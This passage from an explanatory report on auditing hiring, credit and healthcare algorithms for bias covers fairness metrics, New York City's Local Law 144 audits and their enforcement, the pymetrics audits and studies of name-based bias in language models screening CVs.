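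An auditor can also choose, from the many possible comparisons, the ones that give a favorable result. Gerchick and colleagues cite a concern about "discrimination-hacking", in which someone tries different datasets or models until the figures look good. Choosing the groups, jobs and cutoffs before seeing the results makes this harder.

### Error rates

Selection rates don't measure whether the tool's decisions were right. A lender could approve equal shares of two groups while refusing reliable borrowers in one and accepting risky borrowers in the other. The auditor needs to know what happened after the decisions to detect this.

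Suppose a lender refuses everyone whom its model marks as high-risk. Four quantities describe how the model performs for a group:

- The base rate (p) is the share of the group who would default, meaning fail to repay.
- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people marked high-risk who would default.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of defaulters whom the model fails to mark.
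- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of reliable borrowers whom the model wrongly marks.

In this invented example, the model has the same PPV and the same false negative rate for both groups, but the groups have different base rates:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Would default | 300 (30%) | 300 (10%) |
| Defaulters marked high-risk | 210 | 210 |
| Defaulters missed | 90 (FNR 30%) | 90 (FNR 30%) |
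| Reliable borrowers marked high-risk | 140 | 140 |
| Share of marks that are correct | 210 of 350 (PPV 60%) | 210 of 350 (PPV 60%) |
| Reliable borrowers in total | 700 | 2,700 |
| Reliable borrowers wrongly refused | 20% | 5.2% |

A reliable borrower in group A is almost four times as likely to be refused as one in group B. The model wrongly refuses the same number of borrowers in each group, but group A has far fewer reliable borrowers.

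A formula gives the same result for any base rate. The model correctly marks a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For every correct mark, it makes (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong marks by the share of the group who would repay, 1 − p, gives:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For group A, this is 0.3/0.7 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.7 = 0.20. For group B, it is 0.1/0.9 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.7 = 0.052.

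If two groups have different base rates, a model that flags some people correctly and makes some mistakes cannot have the same PPV, false negative rate and false positive rate for both. The lender can only choose which difference to accept. It could raise group B's false positive rate to 20% by refusing more of the group's reliable borrowers, but then only 28% of the people it refused in group B would have defaulted. If it instead lowered group A's false positive rate to 5.2% and kept the PPV at 60%, it would miss 82% of group A's defaulters. A more accurate model would reduce this trade-off but not remove it.

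Two auditors can therefore examine the same model and reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake. One reports that a high-risk mark is equally reliable for both groups, and the other reports that the lender turns away many more borrowers from group A who would have repaid. An auditor who compared only approval rates would find 65% for group A and 88% for group B, an impact ratio of 0.74, and would report that the model fails the four-fifths rule.

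Ferrara defines "statistical parity" as equal rates of positive predictions across groups, and "equalized odds" as equal true positive and false positive rates across groups. The lender's model meets neither standard.

### Calibration

Positive predictive value (PPV) treats everyone above the cutoff alike, whereas calibration measures whether the scores themselves are accurate. A credit model is calibrated if about 10% of the borrowers it gives a 10% risk of default do default, and likewise at every other score. The auditor checks each group separately. If 10% of men with a 10% risk score default but only 5% of women do, the model overstates the women's risk, and some of them will pay more for loans or be refused without good reason.

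A calibrated lending model can still have different error rates for different groups. In a group with a higher default rate, a larger share of people usually have high risk scores, including some who would have repaid, so the model will tend to refuse a larger share of that group's reliable borrowers.

A model can be calibrated and still be crude. If a lender scored every applicant by the average default rate for their postcode, the scores could be accurate on average, but the lender would refuse every reliable borrower in a high-risk area. The auditor should also check whether the model ignores information that would distinguish reliable borrowers from risky ones in the same area.

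### Choosing a measure for hiring, credit and care

For hiring, it is best to start by comparing each group's selection rate for each job at the cutoff the employer uses. Disparate-impact claims start from this comparison, and it doesn't require knowing how applicants would have performed. Employers see only the work of the people they hired. Among those people, the auditor can check whether higher scores go with better work, both overall and within each group.

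Lenders have better evidence, since they know which borrowers repaid. An auditor of a credit model can compare approval rates first and then check calibration and error rates. The false positive rate is especially important because it measures how often the model wrongly predicts default for people who would have repaid. However, a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so any estimate of this rate depends on assumptions about them.

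Equal selection rates are usually the wrong goal in healthcare. Suppose that 20% of one group of patients and 10% of another need extra care, and a hospital's model flags 10% of each. The impact ratio is 1.0, but the model misses at least half of the patients in the first group who need help. The false negative rate matters most here, because an unnecessary call from a nurse does much less harm than a missed illness. For a model that recommends surgery, false positives would matter more. Calibration also matters when doctors use the score to judge how urgently to act.

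In all three settings, the auditor should ask how the organisation recorded the outcome. If managers rated women's work unfairly in the past, a hiring model that predicts those ratings accurately will appear to make few errors. A hospital's records may also show less illness in a group that had trouble getting a diagnosis. Error rates and calibration calculated from such records would reflect the same mistakes, though selection rates might still show a difference between groups that needs explaining.

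### Why a gap does not settle the question

An unequal result can have an acceptable cause. A hospital that hires only qualified surgeons will more often reject applicants from a group with fewer of them. Ferrara proposes a method, CONDOR, for examining such explanations when the auditor can see a ranking and its inputs but not the model's workings. It removes whatever the legitimate inputs can account for from both the ranking and the protected trait, then tests whether the remainders are related. If they are, people with the same relevant qualifications may be getting different ranks because of their group.

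The auditor must first decide which inputs are legitimate, and can't do so using statistics. If an auditor in the *Griggs* case had compared only applicants with the same level of education, much of the racial gap might have disappeared from the analysis, even though the company's diploma requirement was the problem.

For this reason, the legal test covers the purpose of a practice and the alternatives to it, as well as the gap. Bommasani and colleagues do not call the gaps they found illegal, because they had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted success, and they couldn't tell whether a less discriminatory alternative existed. Who has to prove these things is now in dispute. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former agency leaders object to the Office of Legal Counsel's presumption that selection procedures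 are job-related.

Equal results don't prove that a tool is fair, either. Ferrara's thesis describes a model that favours a group on one input and penalises it on another, so that the two biases cancel out in the totals. A hiring tool might give women extra credit for their degrees and mark them down for career breaks. To detect this, Ferrara proposes training a second model to predict each person's group from how much each input contributed to their score. If its predictions are better than chance, the first model is treating the groups differently. But the predictions might also beat chance because one group has more of a qualification that the job requires, so the auditor would still have to judge whether that qualification is necessary.

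## Hiring: the yearly bias audit required in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 requires some employers to have an auditor calculate their hiring software's impact ratios every year and to publish the results. The City Council passed the law in November 2021. After two rounds of public comment and two delays, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), no jurisdiction had previously required bias audits of commercial algorithms.

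### Which tools count

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a "simplified output", such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation. Under the department's rules, a computer must have at least partly chosen the inputs and how much each one matters. The law therefore doesn't cover a filter that a recruiter sets by hand to reject everyone without a driving licence, even if it excludes far more women than men. Software that only transcribes interviews isn't covered either. The rules define a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific job, so the law also leaves out tools that search online profiles for people to invite to apply.

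The tool must also "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The rules interpret this narrowly. At least one of the following must be true:

- The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, such as a recruiter's judgement.

An employer might combine a tool's CV score with an interview and a work sample. It needs an audit if the CV score counts for 40% and the others for 30% each, but not if all three count equally, even though the tool affects applicants in almost the same way. Wright and colleagues point out that two employers can use identical software and only one may need an audit. Each employer decides whether its tool is covered, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision.

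The law became narrower as the city drafted it. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, found that the city changed its proposals after lobbying by major employers and vendors. One interviewee, who sold "pre-audit" services, blamed "quite heavy lobby from the larger employment companies". The duty to get an audit also moved from vendors to employers and employment agencies. Wright and colleagues note that the city has power over employers in its area but not over vendors based elsewhere. Because the duty moved, the company that needs the audit often has neither the model nor most of the data.

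### The auditor and the data

To count as independent under the rules, an auditor must have had no part in using, developing or distributing the tool. It also can't work for the employer or the vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either, but only during the audit. Someone who left the vendor a month earlier could therefore qualify if they had never worked on the tool. The employer or vendor may choose the auditor and pay its fee, so these are commissioned audits. The rules don't require the auditor to have any particular qualification.

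Cen and Alur point out that the rules leave important decisions largely to the auditor, including how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

The rules normally require the auditor to use "historical data", which are records of the tool's use on real applicants or employees at one or more employers. An employer may rely on an audit based on other employers' data if it has never used the tool, or if it gave the auditor its own records to consider. The rules don't set a minimum share for the employer's own data, so a company with 200 applicants could post an audit based mainly on 50,000 people who applied elsewhere.

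"Test data" means any data other than historical data, such as invented applicants. An employer can use an audit based on test data only if there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, and it must publicly explain why it used test data and where the data came from. In the rules' example, an employer that has used a tool for three years and has enough records can't use test data. But the rules don't specify how many records are enough. Statistical significance normally describes a result, such as a gap between two groups, rather than a whole audit, so auditors have to set their own minimum.

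### From the employer's request to the posted table

The City of New York illustrates the process with an invented employer that wants to use a tool to screen CVs and schedule interviews. The employer asks the vendor for a bias audit, and the vendor gives an independent auditor records of applicants to several employers. The auditor sets aside 250 people whose sex or race is unknown and calculates the figures for everyone else. These are some of the results:

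| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47% | 0.98 |
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50% | 0.97 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42% | 0.81 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41% | 0.79 |

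The full audit has 23 rows: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity, and 14 for combinations of the two. The employer must post the results in the jobs section of its website before using the tool. It must also post the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of people in the unknown category and the date it began using the tool. It can instead post a clearly labelled link to another site that has this information.

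The only ratio below 0.8 is for Native American or Alaska Native women. It would have been 0.90 if the tool had selected one more of them. The auditor could have left this ratio out because the group makes up less than 2% of the data. But the auditor would have had to justify the omission and still publish the group's size and selection rate, from which a reader could work out the ratio.

The city's example also contains a mistake. The table by race lists 408 Hispanic applicants, of whom the tool selected 204. The table that divides them by sex lists only 395, of whom it selected 172. Even if the 13 missing applicants did not state their sex, they can't account for the 32 missing selections. Employers don't have to submit their tables to the city before posting them, so a similar mistake in a real audit could easily go unnoticed.

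A real audit can be harder to follow. Gerchick and colleagues examined an audit of HireVue's assessment tools that the clothing retailer Burlington posted in 2023. The auditor, DCI Consulting Group, sorted applicants for allocation analyst jobs into three tiers by the tool's results. It calculated selection rates twice, first comparing the top two tiers with the bottom one, then the top tier with the other two. Women of two or more races were the only group in the table with identical results at both cutoffs. There could be an innocent explanation, such as a small group with nobody in the top two tiers, but a reader can't tell whether that is what happened.

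Burlington also posted an audit for graduate and intern jobs. Its comparison of men and women included results identical to those in an audit posted by Pfizer. Gerchick and colleagues call such repeated results "silent duplicates". They concluded that the audits Burlington, Pfizer, JetBlue and Citizens posted for HireVue tools probably included results from the same analyses. DCI conducted all the audits with silent duplicates. The rules allow employers to share data, so the duplicates don't show that anyone broke the law. But an applicant to Burlington might reasonably assume that the figures on its website describe Burlington's own applicants.

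### No impact ratio is a failing mark

Local Law 144 requires employers to publish impact ratios but doesn't set a minimum. The City of New York gives a second invented example, in which an employer uses a tool to score 168 applicants for "culture fit". The tool scores 75% of Hispanic men above the median but only 25% of Asian women, so the impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33. The law would still let the employer use the tool after posting these results.

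The employer could still be breaking other laws. Local Law 144 preserves applicants' rights to sue and the power of the city's Commission on Human Rights to enforce anti-discrimination law. An applicant could use the published ratios as evidence of disparate impact, though the evidence would be weak with only 12 Asian women in the data.

According to Wright and colleagues, the law is meant to help job seekers avoid unfair tools and to give employers and vendors a reason to make their tools fairer. But job seekers don't learn how biased human recruiters are, because no law requires employers to publish the same figures for them. Someone who avoids a tool with a ratio of 0.75 might apply to a company whose managers are more biased. People who need work also may not be able to apply elsewhere.

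Publication can also discourage employers from commissioning audits. An employer that posts a low ratio may attract a lawsuit, and Wright and colleagues found no federal guidance protecting employers that publish audits under a local law.

### Notice and penalties

At least ten business days before using the tool, employers must tell candidates who live in the city that they will use it and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. They can do this by email or post, in the job advert, or in the jobs section of their website. A general notice on a website is easy to miss, especially for someone who applies through another site.

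The notice must include instructions for requesting a different selection process or an accommodation for a disability. The rules don't require employers to offer a different process, so withdrawing may be the only way for an applicant to avoid the tool, but disability law may separately entitle some applicants to an accommodation. Employers must also disclose what data the tool collects, the source of that data and how long they keep it.

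The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones. Each day that an employer uses a tool without a valid audit is a separate violation, and so is each failure to give an applicant notice. Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year, at $1,500 a day, but add that it's unclear whether the law counts violations by tool, applicant or job advert. They argue that a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, which gives employers a financial reason not to publish an audit.

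### Why a missing audit does not prove a breach

Few employers posted audits when the law took effect. Fleischer-Black followed tips from lawyers and auditors in an early search and found audit results for five companies (*NYC AI Audit Law*).

Wright and colleagues did the first systematic search for employers' audit reports and notices to applicants. In late 2023, 155 students acting as job seekers checked the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices from 13, about 3%.

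Some of the other 95% may have acted lawfully. An employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool doesn't "substantially assist" its decisions. It may have sent the required notice to applicants by email, or posted its audit where the students didn't find it. Other employers may have broken the law, for example because they used a tool without knowing the law existed, or because they commissioned an audit and then decided that publishing it was too risky.

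Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases in which outsiders can't tell whether an employer has broken the law or is exempt. To find out, an investigator would need to know which software the employer uses and how much weight recruiters give its output, and a website doesn't show either. So researchers can count the employers that publish audits, but they can't calculate how many break the law.

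This also makes it hard to tell whether the law reduces discrimination. If the published ratios improve, the tools may have become fairer, or the employers with the worst results may have stopped publishing. An employer could also reduce the official weight of a tool's score until the law no longer applies, while its recruiters keep following the score.

### What 116 published audits show

Gerchick and colleagues searched for about 18 months and collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Counting each combination of a tool and a job as one audit, they found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. At least 11 auditors did the work, and three firms, Holistic AI, DCI and BABL AI, produced more than half of the reports.

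The researchers found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An industry report estimates that more than 98% of these companies use software to manage job applications. Many of the companies without a known audit may still be complying with the law, because their software may not score applicants or may fall outside the legal definition. The researchers also acknowledge that they probably missed some audits.

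| What the researchers found | Share of audits |
|---|---|
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |
| Race or sex missing for some applicants | 83% |
| No identifiable date of first use | 86% |
| No identifiable job or position | 62% |

The 53% figure can be consistent with the earlier study by Wright and colleagues, in which 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8. An audit can contain more than 20 ratios, so there is a good chance that at least one is below 0.8 even if nearly all are above it. The 53% is therefore not an estimate of how many tools discriminate. Some low ratios may also be due to chance in a small group, as in the city's own example.

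All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none came from comparing men with women overall. Gerchick and colleagues also looked at each type of comparison separately, such as all the racial groups in one audit. Of the comparisons with a low ratio, 41% included a non-white group whose rate was less than four-fifths of the white rate. The others had no clear pattern.

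Missing data make the published ratios less reliable. In several audits, the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. The researchers therefore estimated that anywhere from 28% to 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8, depending on what they assumed about the missing data.

Ratios above 1 should be impossible, because the law compares every group with the one with the highest rate. They appeared because auditors disagreed about which groups could be the comparison group. For example, one auditor apparently ignored groups below 2% of the data when choosing the comparison group, but still reported a ratio for a small group with a higher rate. Two auditors could therefore report different ratios from the same data.

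Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, 16% used test data, and the researchers couldn't identify the type of data in the other 9%. In at least one of the test-data audits, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. With large groups, random scores give impact ratios close to 1 however unfair the real tool is. In another audit, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

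Readers often couldn't tell which jobs the historical data covered or how much of it came from the employer that posted the audit, so they couldn't rule out that pooling data across employers had hidden a gap at that company.

The researchers found mixed evidence that employers repeat the audit every year. They could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the tools, and some may have missed the deadline. Some of the new reports appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones, so readers could learn little from them about how the tool had performed since. Employers and auditors also sometimes posted a new report at the old web address, which erased the previous year's results. The law requires employers to keep the latest summary online for six months after they last use the tool, but it doesn't require them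 to keep older ones.

Some vendors and auditors made claims that the figures couldn't support. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit didn't seem to give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" standards it had chosen itself, even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

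### What the auditors said

The Ada Lovelace Institute and Data & Society, an American research organisation, interviewed about 15 auditors and other experts between June 2023 and January 2024. According to Groves, auditors had trouble getting the data they needed. The law was also unclear about whether auditors should only calculate the required figures or examine the tool more broadly. Gerchick and colleagues cite a related study by Groves and others, in which auditors worried that companies could exploit the law's vagueness to select favourable data.

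The auditors also described some benefits. The law gave them a standard test, and some clients adopted better AI and data practices that they might not have adopted otherwise. One interviewee compared the law to the "first pancake", which usually turns out badly but makes the next ones better. Groves is harsher, concluding that the law "resoundingly failed" to create a system of outside audits that made hiring fairer. The evidence that it failed to create a working system is stronger than the evidence that it failed to make hiring fairer. The researchers could identify only about 20 employers that had published audits, but no one had measured hiring before and after the law.

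Auditors also differ over how much work an audit should involve. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by practitioners who have published audits under the law, treats the disparate-impact calculation as a minimum and argues that mathematics alone can't capture the effects of bias. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their company, Eticas, developed to automate the required tests, but they too call those tests a minimum and discuss problems with the law's data and metrics. An employer that only wants to comply has little reason to pay for more than the minimum.

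### How the city enforced the law

The department relied mainly on complaints, although an applicant can't easily tell that an employer has broken this law. In June 2025, its commissioner at the time told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the administration that introduced the law had given it no new resources for the work (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The department had received few complaints and was taking an "education-first approach".

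In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff tested 311, the city's information and complaints line, by calling to report problems with hiring tools. Operators misrouted 75% of the calls, which never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. A low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

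The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results. The staff did not prove a breach in each case, and some companies may have had more than one potential violation. Still, the difference suggests that the department's checks were superficial. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help in deciding whether there were violations.

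The choice of companies was another weakness. According to Timko and Schmidt, the department took the 32 names from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. The check therefore could not have caught companies that broke the law in the simplest way, by using a tool and publishing no audit.

Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their account of the main findings matches those of two law firms. They also give the fullest account of the department's reply. The department said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to route complaints properly, check audits more thoroughly, monitor whether employers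 renewed them each year, and consult the technology office. It also promised to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools.

However, the department declined to study why it received so few complaints, set up a process for finding violations without them, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller concluded that it did have this power but rarely used it. If the department continues to wait for complaints, better checks will mostly affect employers that have already published an audit.

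### Enforcement in 2026 and newer state laws

The department became more active under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November briefing from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

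It is unclear how much of this effort has gone toward Local Law 144. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published their 2025 study, and the Comptroller later described such actions as rare. No fine under the law appears to have become public in 2026, though the department may have acted without announcing it. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report*, Local Law 25 of 2026, requires a study of how algorithmic tools, including those covered by Local Law 144, affect employees.

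Cunningham and Witt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions, and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. Illinois employers must tell employees when they use AI in these decisions, but don't have to commission an audit or otherwise measure disparities. New York City's law requires employers to measure disparities but doesn't limit them.

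Connecticut borrowed parts of New York's law for rules that take effect in October 2027, but left out the bias audit. Employers there will have to tell applicants and employees about the tool and the data it uses. If someone sues for discrimination, the court may consider whether the employer tested the tool for bias. This gives employers a reason to test, but they won't have to publish the results.

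## Hiring: tests by researchers, regulators and courts

In 2020, one group of academics inspected the code of pymetrics, a vendor of hiring tests, and found that it worked as the company promised. A second group analysed four years of pymetrics' recommendations and found dozens of jobs in which Black or Asian applicants did markedly worse, which seems to conflict with the first group's finding.

Applicants to an employer that uses pymetrics play 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. To build a model for a job, pymetrics has at least 50 of the employer's current staff play the same games. It then trains the model to distinguish their results from those of other players in its database. The model scores applicants by how closely their results resemble the staff's, and it never receives data on race or sex.

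### What pymetrics paid researchers to check

pymetrics said that it tested every model before release and released only those that passed the four-fifths rule for sex and race. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), checked whether its software and procedures really did this. pymetrics gave the auditors, who worked at Northeastern University, its source code and the files for seven completed models. It supplied the underlying data for only one of the seven.

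The auditors confirmed that the code calculated impact ratios correctly. They then acted as a dishonest employer might and fed the software manipulated data about current staff, but they never got a biased model past the tests. They also found that the software allowed a pymetrics data scientist to upload a model without testing it. To prevent this, the company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered a reasonable safeguard.

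The auditors also checked how pymetrics handled unfinished games. It replaced missing results with the median for all players, although some racial groups had more missing results than others. When the auditors filled in the missing results in other ways, the model still passed the four-fifths rule unless the employer set a very high cutoff.

The terms were better than those of most commissioned audits. pymetrics paid the university rather than the individual auditors, and paid before it saw the findings. The auditors published the contract and budget, and could report bad results after giving the company 30 days to fix the problems.

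But the audit's scope was narrow. The auditors agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule or examine combined groups such as Black women. They did not check whether the games predict job performance, or audit the company's yearly tests of models already in use. They concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to these limits.

### What four million applications showed

Bommasani and colleagues examined the recommendations themselves. pymetrics gave them records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Under the data agreement, the company had 30 days to review a paper before publication. It could remove only confidential information and could not veto the findings. The researchers could not share the data and had to delete it when the agreement ended, so anyone else who wants to repeat the analysis would have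 to get the data from pymetrics.

The researchers calculated impact ratios for each position separately, since pooled figures can hide gaps. These are their results after the correction for multiple comparisons:

| Group | Applications recommended, all positions | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact against the group | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
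| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

Across all positions, the ratio for Black applicants is 52.5 ÷ 58.3, or 0.90, which passes easily. The 10.6% is a share of the 772 positions with enough data to test, not of all 1,746. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, gives the 25.9% as a share of Black applicants, but the paper shows that it is a share of their applications. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one of the 82 positions is 30.7%.

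If pymetrics had recommended Black and Asian applicants to the affected positions at the same rate as the most-recommended group, about 41,000 more of their applications would have passed its screening. The problem affected Black applicants in 17% of the computing and mathematical positions tested but in only 3% of those in sales.

The researchers also examined combinations of race and gender, which the first audit had left out. They found that 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. Part of the increase may come from the method, because the auditor compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate, and dividing people into more groups tends to raise that highest rate. Gaps between men and women overall were rare.

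The researchers think they undercounted adverse impact because they had to leave out positions with too little data. But only 40% of applicants stated their race, and nobody knows how outcomes differed by race among the other 60%. Many applicants were outside the United States, where the four-fifths rule has no legal force. The data end in 2022, shortly after another company bought pymetrics, so the figures may not describe the tools employers use today.

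The researchers treat "not recommended" as a rejection because a typical position drew 2,400 applications, too many for recruiters to read. They could not see whom the employers interviewed or hired.

### Why the first audit missed this

Both studies can be right. Before releasing a model, pymetrics tested it on a reference group, usually more than 10,000 past players with equal numbers from each protected group. Bommasani and colleagues used actual applicants. A model can treat protected groups evenly in the reference group and still produce a gap among applicants for a particular job, because those applicants may have a different mix of education and experience and play the games differently.

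Wilson and colleagues recognised that the reference group might not resemble real applicants. They considered the company's yearly tests on real applicants a reasonable safeguard, but did not audit them. Neither study shows how often pymetrics ran these tests, or whether it withdrew any of the models with the low ratios. The two studies also used different cutoffs, which could explain some of the difference between their results.

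Sarah Bana, a co-author of the 2026 study, told Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that the results surprised her because the vendor's published audits had shown no measurable bias. She said buyers tend to take such findings at face value. The 2021 audit covered the test before its release, so an employer that read it carefully would have had a reason to calculate the ratios for its own applicants.

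Cooperation on this scale may not happen again. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will discourage other vendors from sharing data. They suggest that legislators consider requiring data access for researchers, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for very large online platforms.

### Rejected by every employer

An audit of one employer cannot show what happens to people who apply to several employers that use the same vendor. pymetrics stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for 330 days, so a person who plays badly once is judged on that result in every application to a pymetrics client during that time. Bommasani and colleagues also found 42 models that were each used by more than one company. A person who applies to two companies that share a model gets the same score at both.

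The researchers use the term "systemic rejection" for cases in which pymetrics recommends a person for none of the jobs they apply to. This happened to 10% of people who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to ten. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so the 4% is about 20 people. The evidence is much stronger for smaller numbers of applications, since more than 35,000 people applied to four.

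Even if employers decided independently, some people would be rejected everywhere by chance. On average, pymetrics did not recommend 42% of applications. If every position had rejected people independently at that rate, about 3% of those who applied to four positions would have been rejected by all of them (0.42⁴), as would about 0.02% of those who applied to ten. The researchers made a more careful comparison using each position's actual rejection rate, and found that systemic rejection was still more common than chance would predict, however many applications people made.

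They also had pymetrics run 939 of its past applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant was recommended by at least 52. People apply to far fewer than 495 jobs, so the researchers simulated applications to jobs like the ones people had actually chosen. In the simulation, an applicant had to apply to about 25 jobs to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent, ten applications would have been enough.

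This does not prove that the shared vendor caused the excess. Some applicants are less suited to most jobs, and employers deciding independently would tend to reject them too. For comparison, the researchers used an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, where the rate of universal rejection was close to chance. But the CVs in that experiment were written to be about equally appealing, which removed one of the main reasons for employers to agree. A better comparison would follow the same real applicants through several vendors' tools.

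### Does a shared algorithm leave more people without work?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that firms' use of the same algorithm need not leave more people without a job. Suppose that 100 people apply to 90 firms, each with one job. If all the firms use the same ranking, the first hires the top candidate, the second hires the next and so on, until ten people are left. If every firm uses a different ranking, ten people are still left. The number of jobs determines how many people go without one, and the algorithms affect only which people those are.

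On this view, one rejection does not mean rejection everywhere, because the best candidates leave the pool as firms hire them. Someone who comes second at the first firm is then first in line at the next.

Kathleen Creel, a philosopher who co-wrote the pymetrics study, gives a different account of the harm. As Hedden and Raghavan describe it, she argues that no human ever considers a person whom the software screens out, so that person never has a real chance at the job. If firms could easily spread those chances more widely, for example by adding some randomness to each firm's screening, the people who are always screened out could reasonably object to a system that doesn't do so.

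Hedden and Raghavan reply that a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance when the season began. They add that getting past the software is worth little to an applicant who doesn't get the job, though they accept that an interview can give the applicant practice and confidence.

Their argument is convincing about the total number of people out of work, but less reassuring about how long the same people stay out of work. If ten people lose out in each of five rounds of hiring, separate rankings might spread the losses over many people, while the same ten could lose out each time under a single ranking. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that long unemployment damages people's health and finances and makes later interviews less likely. Hedden and Raghavan also accept that several different algorithms may together judge candidates better than one algorithm of similar quality,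 because their mistakes can offset each other.

Auditors have difficulty linking rejections across employers because employers can't see one another's. Usually only the vendor can link them, and no hiring law discussed so far requires it to.

### Giving language models CVs that differ only in the name

Employers can also use general-purpose language models to assess CVs. Researchers test these models by adapting the paired tests once used on landlords, and can run hundreds of thousands of trials.

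*Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang, Lin and Tai, 2025) tested five models by having them score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs, with randomly assigned names that suggested a sex and race. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and gave Black men lower scores. At a typical cutoff, the differences would change a person's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points. If an employer hired 50% of one group and 47% of another, the impact ratio would be 0.94.

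Rozado (2025) asked 22 models to choose between two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and then swapped the names and asked again. The models chose the CV with the woman's name in 57% of cases. They also tended to choose whichever candidate came first in the prompt, a fault unrelated to sex that could still keep someone from getting an interview.

Karvonen and Marks (2025) made the task more realistic by adding details such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the best candidates. Simple instructions not to discriminate had worked in plainer tests but failed here. Interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. If a model interviewed 40% of one group and 28% of the other, the ratio of the two rates would be 0.70.

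In an earlier study, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) found the opposite pattern for both race and sex. They tested models that rank CVs by how closely their text matches a job description. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of tests and women's names in only 11%.

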